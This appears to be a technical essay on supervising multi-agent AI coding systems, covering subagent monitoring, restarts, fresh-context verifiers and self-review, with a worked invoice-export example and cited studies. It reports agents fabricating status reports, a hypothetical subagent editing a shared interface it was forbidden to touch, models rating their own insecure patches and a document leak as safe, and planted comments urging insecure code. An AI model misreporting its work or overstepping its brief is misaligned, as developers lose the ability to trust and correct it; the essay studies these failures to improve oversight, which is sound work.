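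Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, built this kind of tracking into its orchestrator. Luan and colleagues describe the orchestrator as planning, delegating, tracking progress and replanning when necessary. After each step, it recorded in a progress ledger whether the task was complete, whether the agents were going in circles and whether they were making progress, and then chose the next agent and its instruction. If the work stalled for too long, it revised the plan. These regular checks still relied on a model's judgement. The 536 failures that Luan and colleagues report include 181 from Magentic-One.

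A subagent can finish its work without its report reaching the main session in time. In *Your subagent finished*, rulestack describes two review agents that seemed to have stopped responding in August 2026. The team reviewed the work in its main session and published it. One reviewer had written its verdict as ordinary text, which went only to its own transcript. The other had sent a message, but the harness held it until the main session finished its turn, hours later. The verdicts contained two findings the team's own review had missed, including a factual error it had already published.

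These reviewers were long-running teammates, unlike an ordinary subagent call, which returns its result directly to the waiting orchestrator. The team now tells reviewers to save their verdicts to a file, which the main session can read at any time. The team also checks an agent's transcript before deciding that the agent has failed.

Limits catch a subagent that never reports. Hall limits elapsed time, tool calls or tokens, files touched and the number of approaches tried, and calls these limits "tripwires, not productivity scores". Reaching a limit is a reason to check the work, but doesn't prove that it has gone wrong. In Bai and colleagues' runs, builds that became playable used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls than builds that stalled, so an unusually high count is at least a warning.

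A subagent can also stop too early. Anthropic notes that, deep into a long session, Claude Fable 5 occasionally ends its turn with a sentence such as "I'll now run X" without making the tool call. This ends the loop, and the orchestrator receives the subagent's stated plan instead of a report. Sending a message to continue fixes this.

### Evidence for each claim

The best protection against false reports is to require evidence for every claim. The PDF subagent's report could include lines like these:

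> Requirement 4 (totals) is verified. The totals test compared 212 invoices and found no differences. The output is in reports/totals.txt. Requirement 9 (speed) is not verified. An export of 1,000 invoices took 9 seconds, but I haven't run 10,000.

The second entry is useful because it includes a promising measurement but leaves open whether the requirement is met. At the measured rate, 10,000 invoices would take 90 seconds, but the program might slow down as memory fills.

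Anthropic recommends a similar rule for Claude Fable 5. Before the model reports progress, it should compare each claim with a tool result from the same session and state which claims it hasn't verified. Anthropic says that in its testing this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to elicit them. Its guide doesn't give the number of tasks or the rate of false reports with and without the instruction. The instruction takes little effort to add, so it is worth using even on weak evidence.

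The audit is limited because the subagent is checking its own work, and it may cite a real test that doesn't cover the requirement. The orchestrator can rerun one or two of the cited commands, but it may need explicit instructions to do so. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. They also saw agents notice contradictions but not act on them.

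Some false claims can be caught only by comparing the report with the files. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a judging agent that checked research reports against everything the agents had produced. Human experts agreed more easily on failures such as code that contradicted the report than on whether an agent had thought deeply enough. A verifier that judges the finished export can make the same comparison, but the orchestrator should open the test output before then.

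### Resuming a subagent or starting a new one

After a subagent fails, the orchestrator can resume it or start a new one. A resumed subagent keeps what it has learned, but also its mistaken ideas. The MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested orchestrators that could do either.

The task was to write programs that meet 423 formal specifications and to prove in Lean that they do. Each orchestrator and its subagents shared 50 model calls per specification. In Yao's first design, the orchestrator gave several subagents different advice on how to approach the proof and let each run for up to five turns. The subagents returned short summaries, and the orchestrator could save a partial proof and send new subagents to continue from it. The new subagents didn't receive the earlier ones' searches, so they spent much of their short runs looking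 up the same mathematical results again.

Yao then let this orchestrator resume old subagents, expecting them to search less and submit more proofs. The resumed subagents searched even more, possibly because the orchestrator's new advice mentioned results that they then looked up. The success rate fell slightly.

A second design gave each subagent ten turns and preserved its full context. The orchestrator could resume that context or start a subagent in a new direction. At first the new subagents started empty. In the final version they usually inherited an earlier subagent's context, together with fresh advice. Yao compared all of these with one agent that worked through its 50 calls without an orchestrator:

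| Arrangement | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted agent | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| First design, new subagents only | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| First design, with resuming | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Second design, new subagents start empty | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Second design, new subagents inherit context | 88.2% | 54.8% |

In the final version with GPT-5.4, after the first subagent failed, resumed subagents solved 48.6% of their 70 cases and new ones solved 18.0% of their 100. This comparison favors resumed subagents because the orchestrator tended to resume those that were already close to a proof. Choosing at random whether to resume a subagent or start a new one would have made the comparison fairer.

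Between the last two versions, letting new subagents inherit an earlier context cut their average number of searches from 15 to 7 and their average number of turns from 7.8 to 5.7. Their success rate barely changed, from 17.9% to 18.0%, but the whole system solved more specifications within its budget. So inherited context saved repeated work even when the subagent was supposed to try something else.

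Menon and colleagues' experiments point to the opposite risk, that a new model may drift if it inherits a context full of drift. Yao's subagents had mostly incomplete proofs, and Lean rejected any bad ones, so their histories were safer to reuse. An orchestrator should usually resume a subagent that needs one more fact or is close to finishing, but a fresh context is safer if the subagent has built its work on a wrong idea. The new brief should include the facts the orchestrator has confirmed and leave out the old subagent's faulty reasoning.

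The orchestrator can also go back to the point where the work went wrong. Luan and colleagues tested this on their 536 failures. Their software checked each step as the agents worked, using fixed rules and a language model as judge. When a step looked suspicious, it rebuilt the recorded run up to that point, added an instruction about the specific problem and let the agents continue from there. They compared this with restarting the whole task and with intervening at other steps:

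| Response | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the run at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |
| Restart with no new information | 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |

Giving a specific correction at the right point worked about three times as often as restarting up to three times. Adding general advice based on the failed answer didn't make a restart more successful, so improving the brief probably requires naming the actual mistake. The study tested one model on web tasks only, and nearly 80% of the failures remained even with the best method.

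Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. With that much variation, one success after a restart is weak evidence that the new brief solved the problem.

### Whether to watch, shorten or wait

Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 favours monitoring subagents while they work. Its suggested prompt tells the orchestrator to delegate and keep working, then adds, "Intervene if a subagent goes off track or is missing relevant context." Correcting a subagent after five minutes wastes less work than correcting it after thirty, and supplying a missing fact may take only a sentence. Anthropic gives no measurements for this advice. Luan and colleagues' results support it, since their method depended on catching a bad step during the run. But they tested the method only on runs that had failed, so their results don't show how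 often it would interrupt a subagent that was about to succeed.

Watching subagents also takes up the orchestrator's context, as Garg found when two status checks returned entire transcripts. Hall prefers runs small enough that nobody has to follow every step. Each run should have one owner, a limited scope, an expected output and a stopping point. "Improve the billing service" has no clear end, so a better task would be to add a check for duplicate charges, show the test and stop before any database change. Hall splits work where one decision ends and another begins, such as between a design and its implementation. If a person can't review a run without replaying its whole transcript, Hall asks for a checkpoint and starts a new task from the verified facts.

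This advice comes from one developer, Hall, who gives no data and acknowledges that delegating a small edit can take more work than making it. Runs can also be too short. In Yao's first design, subagents had five turns, used most of them for searching, and averaged about one proof submission each. Subagents with ten turns did better, though Yao changed other things at the same time. A subtask needs to be long enough for the subagent to use what it reads at the start.

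The remaining option is to leave the subagent alone and judge only the finished result. The best evidence for it is Yao's uninterrupted GPT-5.4 agent, which solved 20 of the hardest 62 specifications within 20 calls, 42 within 30, and 54 by the end. Stopping every unfinished agent at call 20 would have lost 34 of those 54 successes. Yao's final orchestrator was slightly ahead of the uninterrupted agent at call 20, with 35.5% solved against 32.3%, but finished at 72.6% against 87.1%. Yao attributes the difference to the orchestrator's interruptions, which helped when a specification needed a new approach and hurt when it needed persistence.

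Even so, the uninterrupted agent's work was checked, since Lean returned the errors in each proof it submitted. The agents in the thousand-agent Fermat run also had Lean's feedback. Agents on web tasks can go wrong without such feedback. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. None of them found the weather records, but in one rerun the agent answered 30%, based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark marked it correct. Checking only the final answer would not have revealed that the agent had no evidence for it.

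For most coding work, a reasonable approach is to keep subtasks moderately short and have the harness alert the orchestrator only when a subagent edits a file outside its brief, reaches a limit or asks a question. This catches the mistakes that can damage other subagents' work without filling the orchestrator's context with routine progress reports.

### The PDF writer redesigns the shared interface

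In the invoice job, both writers start at minute 10 in the same copy of the project. At minute 22, the PDF subagent finds that the interface cuts customer names to 40 characters. Its instructions are to leave the interface unchanged and report anything missing, but it removes the limit, renames several fields and replaces whole cents with decimal amounts, which its PDF library handles more easily.

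Two minutes later, the CSV subagent's totals tests begin to fail. Its code still expects cents, so it reads €12.50 as 12.5 cents. The subagent checks its own code, finds nothing wrong and runs the tests again. From their status messages, the CSV subagent appears to be stuck and the PDF subagent appears to be making good progress. If the orchestrator corrected the CSV subagent, it would make things worse, because the subagent might rewrite sound code to fit the changed interface.

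The list of changed files shows edits to export/interface, which neither writer may edit. The orchestrator tells both writers to stop editing and reads the changes to that folder. It then asks the PDF subagent which requirement each change serves and what evidence shows the need for it. The subagent can point to a shortened customer name as evidence for the first change, but its only reason for the new field names and decimal amounts is its own convenience.

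So the PDF subagent had found a real defect and then drifted. The orchestrator keeps the correction to customer names, restores everything else and runs the interface's tests. It makes these edits itself because both writers depend on them. Then it writes to the PDF subagent:

> The interface now returns full customer names. I've restored whole cents and the old field names because the CSV writer uses them. Convert amounts inside export/pdf_writer, and don't edit export/interface. Fix any PDF code you wrote for the changed version, then run the totals test and send me its output.

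The CSV subagent needs a different message, saying that its code was right, that a temporary change caused the failures, and that it should rerun its tests before editing anything.

The orchestrator resumes the PDF subagent because the subagent has already gathered information about the fonts and had strayed from the task for only a few minutes. But its context still contains the redesign, so the orchestrator checks the list of changed files again after the next few tool calls. If the subagent has edited the interface again, the orchestrator should start a new subagent and give it the confirmed facts and any PDF code that passes its tests. It would also be sensible to have the harness block writes to export/interface, which is more reliable than another warning.

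Without the alert about changed files, the orchestrator would have found the problem later. If it had divided the PDF work into ten-minute pieces, it would have checked at minute 30, just as the CSV subagent was due to finish, and if it had waited until the PDF writer was complete, it would have checked at minute 40. By then the CSV subagent might have adapted its code to decimal amounts and started on the documentation. All the tests might pass, and the developer would be left with a redesigned interface that nobody had asked for.

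## The case for verifiers with a fresh context

Once every subagent in the invoice job has reported, the orchestrator has two exporters, a user guide and a folder of passing tests. It still has to check whether the export meets its ten requirements, and it can either rely on self-review or start a verifier. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 favours the verifier, because fresh-context verifiers "tend to outperform self-critique". The guide gives no data for this claim and doesn't specify the tasks, the size of the difference or how the model criticised its own work.

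### A much-quoted figure

Lance Martin made the same claim in "Designing loops with Fable 5", a June 2026 post that movez (2026) quotes in *Build self-improving agent system with Fable 5 in 14 steps*. The post includes a test, but it compared two models rather than two ways of checking.

The task was Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best possible language model in ten minutes on eight H100 chips, with a finished file under 16 megabytes. The agent edited the training script, ran it, read the score and chose its next experiment. AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* explains that a separate grader checked nine criteria, such as whether the agent had completed 20 experiments, and that the agent could stop only after meeting all nine. Runs lasted up to eight hours. Fable 5 improved the training process about six times as much as Opus 4.7 did.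 Both models had the separate grader, so comparing them doesn't isolate the grader's effect. movez concludes that without a verifier Fable 5 would have had nothing to push it past its first acceptable result, but Martin's test didn't include a run without one.

Huang (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, Part 2*, wrongly presents two figures as a comparison of separate verifiers with self-critique, writing that in Martin's experiments verifiers caught about 73% of deliberately planted problems and self-critique caught 7% to 33%. movez, AI Architecture Hub and Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* all connect those numbers with a different experiment, in which agents answered a series of questions about a database and kept notes between them. The percentages describe how far each model verified what it wrote in its notes. Fable 5 reached 73% in its strongest runs, or 22 out of 30, and Opus 4.7 ranged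 from 7% to 33%.

### Why a fresh context might help

People give several reasons for expecting a fresh context to help, and they are easy to run together.

One reason to use a fresh-context verifier is that it didn't make the choices it is checking. Suppose the orchestrator had asked the PDF subagent, just after it switched to decimal amounts, whether the amounts were right. The subagent's context would already have contained the decision and the argument for it. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so in this position "agreement is the easy continuation", as UT Austin's lecture puts it.

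A builder can also make a wrong choice without realizing there was a choice to make. Suppose the CSV subagent took "date range" to mean the date the program created an invoice, while bookkeepers use the date printed on it. The tests would pass because they would follow the same reading as the code. A verifier that starts from the requirement might read it differently. According to Anthropic's course material, the purpose of a final check in a fresh context is to keep the assumptions behind the code from influencing the verdict. However, a verifier that runs on the same model may misread the requirement in the same way.

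The builder's history is also long, and much of it is irrelevant to whether the export works. Anthropic's engineers report that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the context window fills. A verifier's context contains little besides the specification and the work.

Finally, the verifier's only job is to check whether the work is right, whereas the builder has to finish the work and will take longer if it keeps finding faults.

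These reasons call for different remedies. If the problem is length, self-review should be nearly as good as a fresh review on a short job, and summarising the history might help on a long one. If the problem is that the builder is committed to its earlier choices, self-review should suffer even after a single exchange. If the role matters most, a builder might review its work well in its old context with a sterner prompt. UT Austin's lecture says the new context "is not automatically smarter", and warns that calling a subagent a reviewer isn't enough to make the delegation useful.

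### A verification of the invoice export

Before the verifier starts, the orchestrator should save one version of the work and stop all editing, or the verifier may test code that another agent is changing. movez suggests giving the verifier its own copy of the repository or a read-only file system, so that its experiments can't change the builder's files.

Besides the specification and the finished work, the verifier needs the means to run the export, including a test database with drafts, cancelled invoices, several currencies and accented names. Without this database, the verifier could only read the code and infer what it does.

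The orchestrator withholds the builder's transcript and final report from the verifier, including any claim that everything passes. Huang warns that a grader that reads the worker's account of the work is doing self-review "with more steps". The builder's claims can also reach the verifier through sources such as commit messages or a notes file, so the prompt has to cover those too. The verifier should have the builder's tests, because they are part of the work, but a passing test shows only that the code does what the test's writer expected.

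A prompt for the job could read:

> Judge whether the invoice export in this repository meets the ten requirements in SPEC.md, using that file, the code in export/, the guide in docs/export.md and the tests in tests/. Change nothing in the project, and write any files you create to /tmp/verify. Don't read notes/ or the commit messages, because they contain the builders' explanations. For each requirement, first decide from SPEC.md alone what you would see if the export met it. Then check by running tools/export, which runs the exporter on the sample database test/billing.db. Try to find an invoice, date range or option that breaks the requirement. Count a test as evidence only if you have run it, read it and confirmed that it checks this requirement. Don't count code comments as evidence. For requirement 10, apply the rubric in docs/rubric.md and quote any sentence that a bookkeeper could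 not follow. Answer PASSED, FAILED or NOT CHECKABLE for each requirement, and give either the command you ran and the relevant output, or the file and line. For FAILED, add the smallest example that shows the fault. For NOT CHECKABLE, say what you would need. Don't suggest improvements that no requirement calls for. If all ten requirements pass, say so. Stop after ten verdicts or 40 minutes, and list any requirement you did not reach.

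In this method, the verifier forms an expectation before opening the code, because reading the code can influence how it interprets a requirement. After reading a function that filters by creation date, a verifier may find it natural to assume that "date range" refers to creation dates.

Three of the ten verdicts might look like this:

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Totals match the billing program | Passed | Compared every exported total with the database and found no differences |
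| 7. No draft invoices | Failed | The March export includes invoice 1107, which has the status "draft, awaiting approval" |
| 9. 10,000 invoices in two minutes | Not checkable | The sample database has only 2,300 invoices, which took 19 seconds |

The third verdict keeps the verifier from having to guess. With only two verdicts, it would have to pass or fail requirement 9 based on a run less than a quarter of the required size.

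For requirement 7, the orchestrator exports March again to confirm the fault, then sends the example to the subagent that wrote the filter. That subagent still has the code in its context, and a specific invoice is harder to dispute than a general complaint. If the developer had said earlier that invoices awaiting approval count as final, the orchestrator would instead reject the finding and add the rule to SPEC.md. For requirement 9, the orchestrator generates a larger database and asks for a new verdict. After the repairs, it should have a new verifier check all ten requirements, since a change to the filter could also alter the totals.

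This procedure can't catch violations of requirements missing from the specification, such as the developer's remark about semicolons. Before starting a verifier, the orchestrator should review its conversation with the developer and add any missing requirements to the specification.

A fresh context also does little if the prompt asks for nothing difficult. In an example from Baeldung, a site of programming tutorials, an evaluator with a fresh context approved the work without really checking it, because its instructions asked only for approval or rejection. Baeldung recommends having the evaluator rerun whatever it can and judge the rest.

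UT Austin's lecture offers a rule for deciding whether a second agent is worth its cost:

chance of an independent find × cost of missing the fault > cost of the review

If a verifier has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would cost the company €400 to fix, the review is worth up to €40. The chance is hard to estimate, but according to the lecture, it approaches zero when the second agent sees the same account of the work and does the same job as the first.

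### Early evidence on self-correction and self-preference

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse, as Song recounts in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). The extra computation of a second attempt did not help by itself. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. The survey traced the failures to finding errors, which is the verifier's job, rather than to fixing them.

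Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2026) presented the same errors to models in two ways, as their own output and as text from outside. The 14 open models tested corrected errors in the outside text that they left alone in their own, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Since the errors were identical, neither their difficulty nor the benefit of a second attempt explains the difference. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, so the rate may be quite different for the models that now run agents.

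Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, uses separate contexts to check a single answer. The model drafts a reply, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In the factored variant, it answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. This variant gave more accurate answers than writing and answering the questions in one prompt that included the draft. It also makes more calls to the model, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

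Researchers have also studied whether models favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and found a link between recognising it and preferring it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the later studies. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the output of related models. Some of the preference may be justified, since a strong model's answers are often better, but Chen and colleagues found that it does the most harm when the model is wrong.

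A fresh context doesn't remove this kind of preference, because the CSV code is just as predictable to a new copy of the same model as it was to the builder. If fresh contexts help, they must do so by removing something else.

### The same patch in an old and a new context

Khullar and colleagues tested how context affects a model's rating of its own work. They had models fix bugs from SWE-bench and then rate how correct each fix was. In the first setup, the model wrote and rated its patch in the same output. In the second, the user asked for the rating in the next turn. In the third, the same model saw the patch in a new context, presented as a proposal in the user's message. They used the benchmark's tests to determine which patches worked.

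The ratings' AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would give 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same output. It therefore ranked about one pair in a hundred wrongly in the new context and eight to eleven in the old one. The AUROC was lower in the old context mostly because GPT-5 gave broken patches higher ratings there.

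A second attempt can't explain this, because the model gave one rating in each arrangement. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before rating the security of code, the bias didn't change consistently.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt placed them where Sonnet's own output would normally be, so the prompt format alone doesn't produce the bias. For both correctness and security, the bias was strongest when the model judging the patch had also written it. Because these exchanges were only a turn or two long, this fits commitment to earlier choices better than distraction by a long history. Rereading its earlier reasoning can't be the whole cause, since the bias appeared even when the rating context left out the reasoning behind the patch.

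Khullar and colleagues told models in new contexts that they had written a patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The labels hardly mattered, and each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. An orchestrator therefore gains little by hiding who wrote the code, as long as it leaves out the conversation that produced it. They tested the labels only in new contexts, though, so telling a builder that is still in its old context that another model wrote the code might help.

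The effect on safety decisions was larger. In one test, the researchers planted code comments that urged the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model itself had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

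This is strong evidence that a fresh context itself helps, though it comes from a narrow task. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, all older than those that now run most agents, and the bias didn't appear in every combination of model and task. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long agent sessions or compacted histories. They do warn that developers may be tempted to ask the builder to judge its own work, because prompt caching makes a follow-up question cheap, but its judgement would probably be worse. A fork of the builder would save the same money and carry the same risk.

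They also warn that a developer who tests self-review on patches from other models will probably find that it works well, and will see the bias only once the agent reviews its own patches.

### Four ways to review the same work

Rating one patch is easier than finding every fault in a finished piece of work. Song tested the harder task with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 pieces in Korean: Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece got five deliberate errors, for a total of 150. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days.

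The same model then reviewed the pieces under four conditions, three times each. The table gives the averages. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched planted errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
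| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Repeated self-review | The whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat the repeated self-review (p = 0.004). Extra computation can't explain that, because the fresh session reviewed the work only once, while the repeated self-review went over it more than once. But the fresh session did only about as well as a single self-review, with no significant advantage (p = 0.26) and slightly fewer of the errors found. This second comparison is the more relevant one for showing that a fresh verifier beats self-critique.

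Song originally reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The second version of the paper corrects the claim. It also leaves out one run of the ordinary self-review, because 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. Including that run would have made the fresh session's lead over self-review statistically significant, so the result of that comparison depends on one doubtful run.

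The reviewers in the original session also wrote in Korean while the fresh ones wrote in English, which complicates the comparison. English may have helped the model reason, but the software that matched reports to planted errors searched for Korean keywords, so it may have failed to credit some errors that the English reviews caught.

Song concludes that a second review is better done in a fresh session. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since the fresh reviews never followed a self-review. A direct test would compare the combined number of faults found by a self-review and a fresh review with the number found by two self-reviews.

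Reviewers that saw the original request scored lower than reviewers that saw only the work, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and they found 13% of the missing features, compared with 19%. This is some evidence against verifying against a specification, and Song suggests that even helpful background can anchor a reviewer. But the prompt for a fresh review contained five general questions, about accuracy, consistency, fitness for the setting, clarity and completeness, and no instruction to give evidence on each requirement. A reviewer without the specification also can't know that an invoice export must leave out drafts. For important work, an orchestrator could use both a verifier that checks each requirement and a reviewer that sees only the code and reports anything that looks broken.

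Even the best condition missed nearly three-quarters of the planted errors, at least by the software's count. The invoice verifier might do better because it runs the code against a test database, which none of these reviewers did. Still, a review that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

Song's own paper gives an informal example of what a narrower role can do. One session wrote the draft, and a fresh session found 15 errors in it, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. Another fresh session, focused on the references, then found that 7 of 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. The earlier reviewer had checked the numbers and the structure but not whether the authors were real. There was no control, so the later session may have found these errors because of its role or just because it was another look. The first published version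 still credited Tsui with two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake later by checking every citation against its source.

### One more review, from the same model or another

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 pieces to separate the effect of a fresh context from the effect of a different model. Song added OpenAI and Google models to the Claude reviewers, for a total of 900 review sessions. A single fresh-context review by GPT-5.4 did about as well as one by the model that wrote the work, with no significant difference in F1.

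The gain came from combining reviews. One fresh Claude review found 27.1% of the errors on average, and two together found 42.7%, so a second attempt helps when each starts in its own context, even with the same model. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%, significantly more than two Claude reviews (p = 0.006). Both pairs used two review calls, so an extra attempt can't explain the difference, though Song didn't match the computation used per call. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from using a different model.

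The fresh reviews have to stay separate for this to work. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review that could build on the first produced 62% more false positives and found no more of the errors. This is a reason to start a new verifier after each repair rather than reuse the old one.

The verifier's model also matters. movez recommends Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, as a cheap grader, and Huang considers Fable 5 at its low effort setting good enough, reasoning that judging evidence is less demanding than producing it. In Song's experiment, the lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower than Claude's self-review in the original session, so its fresh context did not make up for the weaker model. A cheap verifier is safer for checking a requirement like the two-minute limit, where it only has to run a command and read the time, than for judging whether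 the code rests on a misunderstanding of what a draft is.

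## The case for self-review and for mechanical checks

The orchestrator in the invoice job could also do without a verifier by asking each subagent to check its own work, or by using tests and other software to check whatever they can. Both options usually cost less than a second agent, and neither depends on a model that has never seen the job before.

### What the builder knows

Willison counts code reviewers among the useful kinds of subagent, but also writes that the main coding agent is "perfectly capable of debugging or reviewing its own output" if it has tokens to spare. Willison's guide contains no test of this claim. The argument for self-review is that the builder's context includes information missing from the finished code. The CSV subagent dropped a library that garbled accented names, so its context includes a reason to test accents carefully. Its context also shows that it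 guessed how the billing program marks a draft, which a fresh verifier can't tell from the code alone.

The builder doesn't have to reread anything either, and prompt caching keeps its history cheap to process. As with a fork, though, this stops saving money if the review takes many requests.

Recent models also check their work without being told to. Anthropic lists self-verification among the reasons that Claude Fable 5 can spend many minutes on one request. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the answers of 21 open models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model checked anything, but it suggests that some self-review happened before the builder reported.

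Training can improve a model's ability to review its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models learned to judge their own solutions much more accurately and also became good at judging another model's. So the poor results of early self-correction studies may not hold for models trained this way.

The main evidence against self-review is Khullar and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 rated its broken patches more highly in the context where it had written them. But they asked the model to judge its work. An orchestrator can instead ask the builder to list what it guessed and which cases it never ran. Only the builder can supply this list, and it can do so without deciding whether its work is good.

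### What software can settle

If a test can compare every exported total with the billing program's total, there is little reason to ask a model whether the totals look right. The builder's arguments can't change a test's result, and the test can check 10,000 invoices after every edit. A type checker can also cover code that no test has run. If every amount has a type that includes its currency, the type checker will reject any line that adds dollars to euros. A proof checker can establish that something holds for every possible input, which is why nobody had to trust the helpers in the thousand-agent Fermat run.

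*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer given only the code can check only whether the code is consistent with itself. A good test compares the code's output with an expected answer from outside the code. On this view, a model's opinion should count only where no such answer exists, as with the user guide.

### False alarms about deliberate choices

Suppose the orchestrator did pass on the developer's remark about semicolons, and the CSV subagent followed it. Most CSV files use commas, so a fresh verifier that has only the ten requirements may report the semicolons as a fault. If the orchestrator accepts the finding, the subagent will change a correct file to use commas, and the file will then open incorrectly on the accountant's machine. The subagent would not have reported this fault itself, because its context included the reason for the semicolons.

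The reply is that the choice belongs in the specification. Once SPEC.md requires semicolons, the verifier or a test can check for them. But nobody can write down every choice in advance. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, the model has to guess whenever it reaches something the user left open, and some of these gaps appear only deep in the implementation. So the specification has to grow during the work. The orchestrator can collect the builders' guesses, ask the developer about the important ones and add the approved rules. Builders shouldn't add their own choices without approval, because the verifier will then pass any mistake they wrote down.

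A fuller specification won't prevent every false alarm. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes verifiers that add requirements that aren't in the rubric, such as specific wording. When checking coding work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models short programs with written requirements and measured how often they rejected correct code. The models rejected many of the correct programs, and more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also audited the programs. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

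| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected about a third as many programs under the same labels, and correcting the labels removed most of the remaining false alarms. Farrag found defects in 79 "correct" programs that had passed the first audit. The figures in the last row may be somewhat low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that reviewers had rejected.

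Wrongly rejecting even 5.9% of correct programs matters when most programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a reviewer with that rate rejects about 5 of the 90 correct ones and nearly all of the faulty ones, so about one rejection in three is a false alarm. The programs in this study were short and came with their requirements, so missing context would cause additional false alarms.

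A false alarm does the most harm when the builder acts on it. Excluding programs that later proved defective, 28.9% of the fixes that Farrag's reviewers proposed for correct programs failed the tests or didn't run. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same inputs, and drops the complaint if the two behave identically or if the fix fails a test that the original passes. In Farrag's trial, this removed 62 of 195 apparent false rejections. In another 82 cases the two programs gave different outputs, and the requirement supported the reviewer's version in 57 of them. An orchestrator should therefore investigate a complaint if the fix changes the program's behaviour on a specific input, even if every existing test passes.

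### Blind spots that the builder and verifier share

A verifier with a fresh context does not have the builder's history, but if it runs on the same model, it has the same training. The CSV subagent and its verifier may then make the same mistake about how spreadsheets read dates.

Suppose the builder and the verifier each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors escape both. If they tend to miss the same errors, more escape. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this kind of overlap:

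both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 0.3, the product of the two square roots is 0.21. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that escapes is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent misses.

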